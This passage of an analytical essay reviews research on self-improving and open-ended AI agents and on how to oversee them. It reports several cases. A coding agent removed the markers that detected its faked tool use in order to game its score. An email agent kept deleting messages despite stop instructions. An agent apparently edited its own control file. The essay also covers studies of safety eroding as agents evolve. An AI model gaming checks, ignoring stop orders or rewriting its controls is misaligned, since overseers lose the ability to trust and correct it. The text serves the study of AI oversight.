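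Some of the improvements were also useful with other models. The best agent from the SWE-bench run raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19 to 59.5 per cent. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues take both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second seems to be weak evidence.

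### The 2026 successors

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with an agent that used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, and solved 68.3 per cent of a 60-task SWE-bench sample before it had edited its own code. Newer language models had raised scores more than all the self-editing in the 2025 experiment, so scores are comparable only between systems that use the same model.

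One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by their descendants' results as well as their own. Suppose agent A solved four tasks out of ten and its descendants solved 36 out of 50, while agent B solved six out of ten and its descendants 20 out of 50. A's family succeeded 67 per cent of the time and B's 43 per cent, so the system will usually edit A next, although B itself solved more tasks. The family's success rate measures an agent's value as a stepping stone, but only once the agent has some descendants. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives the system's score on 60 SWE-bench tasks as 56.7 per cent, with a different model from the one in the 2025 experiment.

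The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this selection rule and gives the agent more evidence when it edits itself. The agent can compare its attempts at several tasks, which helps it distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. It can also compare its failed attempt at a task with another lineage's attempt at the same task. Liu and colleagues gave both systems the same starting agent, 200 task evaluations and 24 edits.

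| Test | Starting agent (%) | Huxley-Gödel Machine (%) | Mendel Gödel Machine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to three tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few random seeds. The lead on Polyglot is much larger.

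*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets a group of agents share their experience, and reports better results for the same number of evolved agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system selects parents for novelty as well as performance.

The original system couldn't change the step that proposes improvements, so "self-rewriting" overstates what it could do. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that step editable too. The new system did about as well as the original on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots. It developed its own memory and performance tracking, and its improved procedure for making changes carried over to grading mathematics. In the main experiments, people still set the tests and the rule for choosing parents. The researchers say these results don't establish unlimited or accelerating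 self-improvement.

### An agent that removed its own honesty check

The language model in the original system sometimes wrote a convincing record of using a tool to run tests, all of which passed, without running anything. The agent then read this record as part of its history and treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the system could stop itself from faking tool use. They scored agents on three coding tasks, giving a maximum of 2 to those that used real tools throughout and showed no sign of faking them. The agent's code added special markers to its records whenever it used a real tool, so if the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

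After 150 rounds, one agent had reached 1.67 by honest means, including deleting claims about tools that the model hadn't used. Another had a perfect 2 after two edits in its lineage. Against its instructions, it had removed the markers, so the check could no longer detect faked tool use and the underlying problem remained. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this sort of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

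Sakana AI developed the system with Clune's laboratory, and its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, says the traceable lineage let the researchers catch the problem quickly. The archive links each agent to its parent and its code changes, so a reviewer can find the edit that preceded a suspicious jump in the score.

The lineage record was useful partly because the agents couldn't edit it. A fixed outer program maintained the archive, whereas the markers came from the agents' own code. A later system that could edit its own record-keeping would lose this protection. Someone also has to read the changes, which is manageable for 150 agents but would be much harder for 150,000. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-editing could produce code too complicated for people to understand, and a complete history of such code would be of limited help.

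The researchers also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and let them change only their own Python code. They monitored the agents and found no sign of malicious behaviour. Cheating was possible in the main experiment because o1 had access to the benchmark's private tests when it proposed improvements. The researchers checked the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers.

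### Whether the archive was to blame

The score was part of the problem because it rewarded the absence of a warning sign, which an agent can remove without becoming honest. Self-editing gave the agent a way to remove it. But this kind of failure requires neither self-editing nor an open-ended archive. In one of Novikov's examples, a program under directed search changed the stored correct answer that its evaluator used. In both cases, the search could change something that the evaluation depended on.

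The archive seems the least likely cause of the cheating. The cheating agent appeared after two edits, without a long series of weak ancestors, so a search that always picked the best scorer could have found it too. Such a search would then have built every later agent on the cheating one, whereas the archive also kept the agent that scored 1.67 without cheating. But Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment without the archive, so this is an inference from one lineage.

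Separating the agent from its evaluation would address the problem more directly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that keeps a change to its own code only after a hidden evaluation. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

### Safety changes as agents learn

An agent can also become less safe without tampering with any check. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that changed their memory, tools, workflow or model weights. In one experiment, a coding agent worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. In another, an optimiser spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for writing short programs. The researchers then asked both systems to write harmful software.

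| What changed | Measure | Before (%) | After (%) | After the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory | Harmful requests succeeded | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow | Harmful requests succeeded | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

Both remedies were extra instructions, one for the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, and the other for the workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer. The new workflow, which produced three answers and selected one, looked harmless but tended to select the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that answer could also be the most harmful.

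Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely until about round 60, then abruptly got worse, so an overseer who tested it at round 50 would have had no warning. Its logs recorded that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned that refunds earn good ratings.

In the researchers' tests of tools across eight language models, agents created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. There is no earlier score to compare this with, so the tests don't measure change over time. The researchers propose scanning each new tool for weaknesses and checking it again before reuse, but they didn't test this. When agents had to judge outside code that contained hidden malicious instructions, asking them to assess its safety first raised one model's refusal rate from 7.3 to 69 per cent.

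Changes to a model's weights had similar effects. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, models became less safe after training on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A short round of safety training then raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe tasks completed by SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent.

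Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tracked three small models over 500 steps of self-training with two algorithms. Refusal rates fell from 96–99 per cent to around 70–75 per cent, mostly in the first 200 steps. Their remedy identifies the internal features that contribute most to refusals, fewer than 2 per cent of the total, and adds a penalty for changing them during training. They report that this preserves safety better than adding a safety reward, with little loss of ability. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it wouldn't work for an agent whose developer can reach the underlying model only through a company's interface.

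Other work suggests that the problem doesn't correct itself. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), attacks on household and web agents became more successful soon after the agents began reusing their experience. No model returned to its original level of safety, and safety declined further in runs longer than 800 steps. *SEABench* (2026) gave the same tests to agents that had evolved and agents that hadn't. The evolved agents failed on safety in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), compared with 833 (24 per cent) for the others. The tests were designed to provoke failures, so the difference between the groups matters more than either rate.

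### What the agents were trying to do

All of these agents had explicit tasks or rewards. The coding agent was solving SWE-bench problems, the workflow optimiser was maximising a programming score, and the service agent was learning from customer ratings. The models that invented their own training tasks come closest to open-ended search, but they were still rewarded for proposing learnable problems and solving them. The loss of safety in these agents is therefore not evidence that searching without a goal is dangerous. It fits better with the idea that optimising a score weakens qualities the score doesn't measure, though the studies don't prove that either.

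*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) also cautions that existing results don't establish how often safety declines when nobody is attacking the system. To find out, researchers would need harmless training experience, a fixed set of safety tests, and records of which changes the system selected, rejected or never had available. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive would supply part of these records, but it omits the child agents that the system discarded.

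Rejecting more changes can also block improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of accepted updates that made agents worse, from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5 per cent. The tests used to accept or reject changes agreed with later results only about 56 per cent of the time, so the safeguards mostly made the system more cautious rather than better at telling good changes from bad.

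None of these studies compared the safety of agents from an open-ended archive with that of agents from a search that always edits the best scorer. The Darwin Gödel Machine already has both versions, but Zhang and colleagues compared them only on coding ability. Liu and colleagues say that they did no dedicated safety audit of the agents that the Mendel Gödel Machine produced. Researchers could give both versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine the same coding tasks and test every new agent on a fixed set of harmful requests that never affects selection. If refusals fell equally in both, the archive would not be the cause.

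## The argument that open-ended search is hard to predict and oversee

The case that open-ended search is dangerous in itself rests mostly on general arguments. Ecoffet and colleagues set out an early version in 2020. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a formal definition and a list of risks in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Sheth, Wehner and colleagues give the most detailed version in *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

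### A definition based on prediction

The definition involves a system that produces one result after another, such as pictures or versions of a game-playing program, and an observer who tries to predict them. After seeing the first t results, the observer predicts a later result T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), measures how far off the prediction is, and E[ℓ(t, T)] is its average over the system's randomness. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

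- *Novelty*: for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at t, a harder result to predict will always come along.
- *Learnability*: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who has seen more of the history predicts better.

Suppose one observer looks at result 1 and then stops learning. Her expected loss rises from 2 on result 10 to 3 on result 20 and 4 on result 30, as novelty requires. A second observer follows the system up to result 20 and has an expected loss of 2.5 on result 30, which is lower than the first observer's, as learnability requires. These four numbers can't establish either condition, because both have to hold at every step, but they illustrate how later results can be harder to predict from result 1 alone and still become easier to predict as an observer sees more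 of the system's output.

Hughes and colleagues use a television showing random static to explain why an open-ended system needs both novelty and learnability. An observer soon learns the statistics of the static, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new kinds of static, the observer keeps being surprised, but seeing the old channels doesn't help them predict the next one.

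Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. An engineering student could learn from a series of aircraft designs that would mean nothing to a mouse and would not surprise an alien with vast knowledge of aeronautics. The observer decides which features are interesting by choosing a loss function, but must choose it before knowing anything about the system. Open-endedness also depends on the time span. AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned from billions of possible tasks in a simulated world, produced few new abilities after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended only over about that period.

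Neither condition specifies how large the change must be. Losses of 4, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and so on, never reaching 5, would satisfy the novelty condition even though the first observer's predictions hardly get worse. The definition also doesn't specify whether an observer who keeps up with the results gets better or worse at predicting new ones. If the second observer had a loss of 2.2 on result 20 after seeing ten results, her later loss of 2.5 would mean her predictions had got worse, whereas an earlier loss of 2.8 would mean they had improved. Both histories fit the definition, so an overseer can't use it to tell which one applies to her.

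### Systems with goals can be open-ended too

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended, although it had the explicit goal of winning. They treat the successive versions of the program in training as its results. Expert players find its moves improbable and can learn from them, but later versions still beat players who have learned from them. POET also qualifies until its walkers can cross every possible course. Each mutation changes a course only slightly, so a course's ancestry is a good guide to its current form.

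Novelty search in a closed maze, by contrast, probably fails the definition in the long run, even though no goal guides its selection. Doncieux and colleagues argue that it ends up covering the reachable floor evenly. If so, an observer can learn that even spread, and later results will be no harder to predict, just as with the static.

This is a problem for Sheth and colleagues, who adopt the definition and then contrast open-ended systems with the supposedly more predictable ones that maximise a fixed reward. But the definition allows a fixed reward, so any unpredictability that follows from the definition also applies to AlphaGo. The claim that open-ended systems have no goal is a separate assumption. It may well be true of the systems they have in mind, but we can't conclude from the formulas that removing the goal makes a system hard to predict.

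### From surprise to harm

Sheth and colleagues first translate losses into probabilities by assuming that a lower loss means the observer had given the result a higher probability. They infer that there will always be later results that the observer gives a lower probability on average. The assumption is correct for a single result under the usual logarithmic loss, but the inference about averages doesn't follow.

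Suppose the observer always gives the actual result at step 10 a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 1 bit. She gives the actual result at step 20 a probability of 0.99 six times out of ten and 0.01 the other four. Her average probability has risen to about 0.6, but her average loss has also risen, to about 2.7 bits, because each miss has a loss of about 6.6 bits. The mistake does little damage to the argument, since the rising loss is what matters to an overseer. It does suggest that growing unpredictability needn't feel like growing confusion, because an overseer could be right most of the time and very wrong the rest.

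A more serious gap is that surprising behavior need not be harmful. A program that composed ever more unexpected melodies could meet both conditions without hurting anyone. Harmful behavior can also be predictable, as when a program sends the same fraudulent email every morning. Sheth and colleagues give the example of a system that makes scientific discoveries, some of which might help someone create a dangerous biological agent. The example is convincing because such discoveries exist and the system could reach them, whereas visitors to Picbreeder could breed nothing worse than an unpleasant picture.

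The argument therefore needs a further premise about what the system can reach and do. If that premise holds, unpredictability is a problem because safety engineers often work from a list of possible failures, and nobody can write a complete list for results that don't exist yet. For this reason, Sheth and colleagues prefer to treat safety as continuing risk management. But whether the premise holds depends on the system's surroundings and permissions, which a designer can limit without adding a goal.

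### Safety checks that expire

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a safety check can go out of date. They define the risk of a result A, as judged at time t, as

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

where h(A) is the harm it does and M_t is the observer's model at that time. A result is acceptably safe if its risk is no greater than a threshold, ε. Certification fails over time if the observer accepts one future result at time t but a later one exceeds the threshold:

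R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε, where t < t′ < t*.

For example, if the threshold is 0.1, the observer at step 1 might estimate the risk of result 10 at 0.05 and the risk of result 30 at 0.2, so approving result 10 doesn't mean approving result 30.

But both estimates in the formula come from the observer at step 1. She already expects result 30 to be too dangerous, so she can stop the system before it gets there. It would be much more worrying if she estimated the risk of result 30 at 0.05 now and, after following the system to step 20, realised that it was 0.2. Writing that down takes two states of knowledge:

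R₁(A₃₀) ≤ ε and R₂₀(A₃₀) > ε.

Sheth and colleagues warn that early results may not be representative of later ones, a warning that fits this case more closely than their formula does.

They write a matching formula for alignment, with a loss that measures how far a result departs from human values. Here they concede that the failure can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone, because neither condition mentions values. The same is true of the risk formula, because neither condition mentions harm. The formulas describe what an expired check would look like, but only experiments can show how often checks expire. One example is the customer service agent that behaved safely for about 60 rounds, but it was learning from customer ratings, so it doesn't show that the problem comes from lacking a goal.

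Sheth and colleagues' practical advice is sound anyway. They want developers to keep testing these systems as they change, and to change the tests too. It would be sensible to keep some tests fixed, since an overseer can't tell whether a system has become less safe if every test changes each month.

### Incidents with personal agents

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems aren't yet in wide use, but they cite incidents with OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, as early signs of the same problems.

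In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email. According to her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. Goldman (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, adds that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and it lost her instruction to wait. It started deleting emails and continued despite several messages telling it to stop, until she ran to the computer. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

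The agent kept working on the task Yue had given it after losing one of the limits on that task. The incident is a good example of a safety check that no longer applied, because weeks of success in a small inbox were little evidence of how the agent would behave in a large one. The inbox was bigger, but the agent hadn't evolved or searched for novelty. An email system that refused every deletion without Yue's approval would have prevented the damage, regardless of what the agent remembered.

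Sheth and colleagues describe another incident that is closer to their concern, though their only source is a post by CrewClaw. An OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to SOUL.md, a file that guides its behaviour, and the user noticed only two weeks later. If the report is accurate, the agent was changing the means by which its user controlled it. But an agent with a fixed task can also do this if it has permission to edit the file, as the coding agent did when it removed its own honesty check.

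### Tracing and repeating results

Another claim is that overseers will struggle to explain why an open-ended system produced a particular result. Sheth and colleagues point out that small early differences can spread until two runs have little in common, and that the intermediate conditions may be impossible to recreate. The usual way to find a cause, changing one thing and comparing the outcomes, is less informative when the change affects everything after it.

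Several of the systems described earlier are easier to trace than one would expect from this argument. Picbreeder and the Darwin Gödel Machine both saved the ancestry of every result they kept. Ancestry shows what a result came from, but not why it arose. To find out why, someone has to restart the process from saved copies, as researchers did thousands of times with frozen bacteria.

Nobody can save and restore the outside world, so it is hard to repeat a run of an agent that exchanges messages with real people. This is a real problem for the deployed agents that most concern Sheth and colleagues, who attribute it partly to the lack of an explicit objective. But having an objective didn't make outcomes repeatable in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, where a few fitness-based runs succeeded and most failed. Repeatability seems to depend more on what people record and whether they can restore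 the environment.

### Results that people can no longer follow

Learnability may help overseers, since people who keep watching a system should predict it better than people who stop. Hughes and colleagues rely on this in their discussion of safety. People have to understand a system's results at least partly to guide it, and if the results become too complicated to learn from, the system is no longer open-ended for human observers. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat understandability as a minimum requirement for both usefulness and safety. They suggest building systems that teach people about their discoveries and point out unexpected ones that might be important.

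However, a system can keep running after it no longer meets a definition. Hughes and colleagues note that an average Go player eventually can't improve by studying a superhuman program, while the program keeps improving. Memory is another limit. Someone who reads ever harder encyclopaedia articles will at some point forget the early ones, and a longer history then stops helping. An AI observer with a better memory might keep learning after people no longer could, so Hughes and colleagues want human observers to take priority where safety is concerned.

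An open-ended system can be hard to steer even when people understand it. People can change the reward of a single trained agent, but an open-ended system often has no reward to change. Hughes and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to steer such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended. Steering also affects how useful the system is, because one exploring all of mathematics might spend its time on obscure theorems. They also expect some failures to come from the way people and AI systems interact, even if each part is safe. They would like the whole arrangement to become stronger with every failure it deals with, since nobody may be able to predict these failures, but this can only work for failures small enough to recover from.

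### Safety, speed and novelty

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended AI faces a trade-off between safety, novelty and speed (the rate at which a system produces results). In one place they claim only that no system can maximise all three at once, but elsewhere they make the stronger claim that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third".

The stronger claim can't be right for every system. Suppose a bug keeps crashing a search and also lets it write files outside its test environment. A developer who fixes the bug makes the search faster and safer without making its results any less novel. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only when such easy improvements run out, and Sheth and colleagues don't show that current systems are near that point. They describe the trade-off as structural but don't prove it or give a way to measure the three quantities.

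Their evidence is the rapid growth of OpenClaw, which they report gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days of launch. They also report that its public registry grew to more than 5,400 add-ons and that a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched*, the source they cite for the audit, dates it to late January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, and seems to describe an audit of the agent itself rather than the registry. In either case, the numbers suggest that OpenClaw spread faster than anyone could secure it, which also happens with ordinary software. The numbers can't demonstrate a trade-off without a comparison with a slower or less inventive project.

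Sheth and colleagues add that open-ended search can waste computing power. They cite FunSearch, which needed about a million iterations to find a better rule for packing items into bins. But FunSearch was optimising a fixed score throughout.

Their advice on the trade-off is moderate and doesn't depend on the strong claim. They would accept weaker guarantees in art and games, and slower, more cautious exploration in drug discovery or medical diagnosis. They worry most about unconstrained deployment where a failure could be severe or irreversible.

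### Objections they answer

Sheth and colleagues respond to three opposing views, including some researchers' expectation that groups of agents will come to cooperate and regulate themselves. They reply that coordination in a controlled experiment isn't evidence of reliable safety outside it, and that groups can also amplify failures. That seems right to me, because agents can cooperate on harmful projects as easily as on good ones.

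Other researchers see open-ended methods as safety tools because they can generate a wide range of attacks that expose a model's weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues call this an important positive case, but say that the same mechanisms can produce failures that are harder to predict. This use still counts somewhat against the claim in their title, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*. If some of the best tests of other models are open-ended, delaying them would also delay finding safety problems in those models.

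A more sceptical view is that constraints on open-ended systems either won't work or will destroy what makes them valuable. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to restrict development broadly, only to analyse the risks early. This doesn't answer the worry that constraints won't work, since spotting a danger early is of limited use if nobody can do anything about it. It also fits poorly with their opening position that people must address the risks "before further development".

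### Indirect control

Ecoffet and colleagues made a related argument six years earlier without a formal definition. They argued that the designer of an open-ended search chooses incentives and starting conditions that may be very far removed from the eventual results, and that even small changes to those conditions can have effects nobody could predict. But they left open the possibility that broader patterns are regular enough to predict and use.

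Their examples from breeding and ecology include both successes and failures. People bred dogs from wolves, and researchers produced tame foxes within 30 generations, so people can reshape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused great ecological damage without solving the problem they were meant to solve. The breeders decided which animals reproduced and could watch the results, but the people who released the toads had no such control afterwards. This is a good argument for keeping a search contained while people are still learning about it.

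Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the tension between creativity and control by imagining two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency tells scientists what to work on and restricts what they can tell each other. The controlled society would probably make little progress, while the free one might publish better ways to make biological or nuclear weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't recommend either society. They use the comparison to show that nobody knows how to get the most benefit from a system of innovation with the least risk.

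The comparison combines control over what scientists study with control over what they publish, and the two can be separated. In the free society, the danger came as much from sharing discoveries as from the lack of a central plan. A society could let scientists choose their own subjects and still restrict the publication of dangerous findings. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a real example, the responsible disclosure of software vulnerabilities by computer security researchers. Similarly, a search program could explore freely in a closed environment while people review whatever leaves it.

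### Agents that outgrow their incentives

Much AI safety research assumes that an advanced agent will hold firmly to its objective, so even a small error in the objective could be disastrous. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that turns all the planet's resources into paperclips because someone told it to make as many as possible. This example relies on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong have defended. The thesis holds that an agent's capability and goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have a trivial goal.

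Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the thesis has fairly strong philosophical support. But people have outgrown evolution's incentives by reasoning about their own desires, and designers of open-ended search might want their agents to do the same. An agent that could recognise that making paperclips is pointless would be safer.

Humans are not a counterexample to the orthogonality thesis, which is only that capable agents with trivial goals are possible. But the thesis doesn't imply that such agents are likely, either. The disagreement is about what an open-ended search would tend to produce, and humanity is a single example. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the answer may depend partly on whether moral realism, the view that some ethical claims are objectively true, is correct, though they don't claim that it is. If it is, capable agents might reason their way to the same moral conclusions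 as people.

Even if agents tended to outgrow bad incentives, oversight would be a problem, because an agent that can reject a pointless goal can also reject one its designers wanted it to keep, such as allowing people to correct it. The designers would then be relying on the agent's judgement when they had hoped to check it. I think this makes outgrowing incentives a poor safety plan, even for someone who believes it went well for humans.

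### A person choosing during the search

Among the proposed means of oversight, the one with the most direct experimental support is letting a person guide the search while it runs. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley tested this in the two mazes that Lehman and Stanley had used. The user saw 12 robots on a screen, each with a line showing its path through the maze, and selected the promising ones. The user then chose one of three operations:

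- *Step* produced one new generation of offspring from the selected robots, as on Picbreeder.
- *Novelty* ran novelty search in the background, starting from the selected robots, until it had found at least 12 new behaviours to show.
- *Optimize* ran an ordinary search for the exit, starting from the selected robots.

Woolley and Stanley asked six people who knew about evolutionary algorithms to each evolve five solutions per maze, giving 30 runs per maze. They compared these with 30 runs of novelty search and 30 of fitness-based search.

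The users had an obvious advantage, because they could see the route. To find out how much this explained, Woolley and Stanley added a search that rewarded robots for following the correct route. They placed invisible waypoints along it, and a robot's fitness was

f = n + (1 − d),

where n is the number of waypoints it had passed and d is the fraction of the distance still left to the next one. A robot that had passed three waypoints and had 40 per cent of the next stretch to go would score 3.6.

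| Measure | Person and novelty search | Novelty search | Fitness: nearness to exit | Fitness: waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze: mean evaluations | 6,729 | 22,116 | 55,066 | 22,594 |
| Hard maze: mean evaluations | 7,481 | 33,320 | only 4 of 30 runs solved | 26,954 |
| Medium maze: mean hidden neurons | 0.23 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Hard maze: mean hidden neurons | 0.5 | 3.3 | not reported | 3.5 |

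(Hidden neurons are those between the network's inputs and outputs.)

The users needed about a third as many evaluations as novelty search in the medium maze and less than a quarter as many in the hard one. They made about 30 choices per run, or one for every 220 to 230 robots tested. Including the time they spent looking at the screen, they took about five minutes in the medium maze, 2.8 times faster than novelty search, and about seven minutes in the hard one, 3.5 times faster.

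Rewarding the correct route did no better than novelty search in the medium maze and only somewhat better in the hard one, so knowing the route can't fully explain the users' success. Woolley and Stanley think people also notice warning signs that are hard to express in a formula, such as a robot that doubles back on itself before returning to the right path. Few robots finished in the dead ends and many finished around junctions where a robot had to learn to turn, which fits this explanation.

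Woolley and Stanley describe the method as free of explicit objectives, but they asked the users to solve the mazes, and the *Optimize* operation rewards robots for approaching the exit. The goal now came from the users instead of the code, along with their ideas about how a good robot moves. The experiment is evidence that some bias from people can help a search. It also shows that occasional human decisions can redirect thousands of automatic ones without slowing the search, which is encouraging for oversight.

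The maze study did not test safety, since no robot could do any harm and the users weren't trying to prevent anything. Users could also see a robot's whole behaviour at a glance, as a line on a map, whereas a program of several thousand lines or a month of an agent's emails would take much longer to judge. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest similar studies to test whether human choices can make the products of a search safer. One simple version would mark part of the maze as forbidden, ask users to guide robots to the exit, and count how many robots entered the forbidden area with and without that guidance.

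Sheth and colleagues also recommend human guidance but acknowledge that people can't inspect everything. They propose lightweight monitors that screen every result and pass doubtful ones to more capable reviewers. They also propose overseers that evolve alongside the system. These might keep up with new kinds of results, but people would then have to predict and check the overseers as well.

### Limits on distance and complexity

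Another proposal, constrained exploration, keeps a search within a set distance of behaviours that people already consider safe. Sheth and colleagues present it as a direction for research and report no tests on an open-ended system. They take the idea from reinforcement learning, where related methods include "shields" that block dangerous actions.

Suppose ε is 1. If each new behaviour that passes inspection joins the safe set, ten steps in the same direction can take the search 10 units from where it began, so how well the constraint works depends on the inspections. If the safe set never grows, the search can't go more than one unit beyond it and will eventually run out of substantially new behaviours. A designer also has to choose how to measure distance. For an email agent, archiving a message and deleting it might count as close because both remove it from the inbox, but only archiving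 is easy to reverse.

Complexity budgets would limit how much each result could differ from the one before, or how much more complicated it could be. Sheth and colleagues report no tests of these either. A budget of ten changed lines per version would make each change to a program easy to read, but after 50 versions the program could differ from the original by 500 lines. The budget would give people time to keep up, but this would help only if they reviewed the changes. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its danger, because deleting one line that makes the program wait for confirmation could do more harm than adding a hundred others.

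Under the formal definition, the budget could instead be based on the overseer. The search would pause whenever her expected loss on upcoming results exceeded a limit, and continue once she had studied enough of the history to bring it down. With a limit of 3, the search could go on to result 30 under the observer who had followed it to step 20, whose loss there is 2.5, but not under the one who stopped learning at step 1, whose loss is 4. Estimating the loss on results that don't exist yet would be difficult, and a predictable result could still be harmful, but this rule would at least tie the pace of the search to what people understand.

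Restricting the actions a system can take outside its test environment depends much less on predicting its ideas. Sheth and colleagues suggest such restrictions to reduce risk while researchers develop better oversight methods. But moving a system out of the test environment is itself risky because the real world may differ from the simulation. Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying this with few resources by training POET's walkers in one simulator, then testing them in a more realistic one or in the original with some physical constants changed.

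### Forked runs

Ecoffet and colleagues propose forking a run into copies with different random seeds, which would measure predictability directly, but they do not run the experiment. The replay experiments with digital organisms and bacteria used similar methods, although Ecoffet and colleagues note that the digital ones did not look at safety or involve recent open-ended algorithms.

Forking a search at different times could also show when it becomes committed to a direction. If copies made at step 1,000 end up far apart but copies made at step 5,000 stay together, the search probably became committed between those steps, and an overseer would know which part of the record to examine.

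Rare disasters are harder to detect. Suppose ten copies are all harmless. If each copy had a 26 per cent chance of a disaster, the chance of seeing none in ten would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ten harmless copies therefore suggest only that the risk is below about a quarter. To be as confident that it is below 1 per cent, researchers would need about 300 harmless copies. Running that many might be affordable for robots in a maze, but not for a system as expensive as the Darwin Gödel Machine.

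Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest trying many combinations of selection pressures and environments to find settings that reliably steer the outcome. More ambitiously, researchers could train a controller that receives an exact description of what they want and chooses incentives to steer the search toward it. This would test whether anyone can steer an open-ended search at all, but it assumes that people have already described what they want, including everything the system should not do.

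### Finding some niches without entering others

Some searches must avoid certain results entirely. An engineer may want a robot to discover many ways of moving without ever trying one that breaks it. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem selective discovery, and propose a benchmark based on MAP-Elites and its grid of niches. The program would receive lists of wanted and unwanted niches, and would have to find high-scoring candidates for the wanted niches without ever finding one for an unwanted niche. They hope that relationships between niches could guide the program, so that a search for pictures of lighthouses could stay well away from pictures of weapons.

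The benchmark is easier than the problem that motivates it, because it allows the program to test a candidate that scores poorly in an unwanted niche, whereas a robot can break itself on its first attempt. Avoiding every dangerous test requires predicting which candidates are dangerous. A predictor that caught 99 per cent of dangerous candidates would still miss about ten if the search proposed 1,000 of them. The route to a wanted niche might also lead through an unwanted one, and the search would then have to find another route or give up.

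For novelty search, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a simpler benchmark of discovering as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. That would be difficult in Lehman and Stanley's mazes, where the search got past the walls by first crashing into them. If crashes were off limits, the search would need another source of information about the walls, perhaps a simulation in which crashing does no damage or a person who can see the whole maze.
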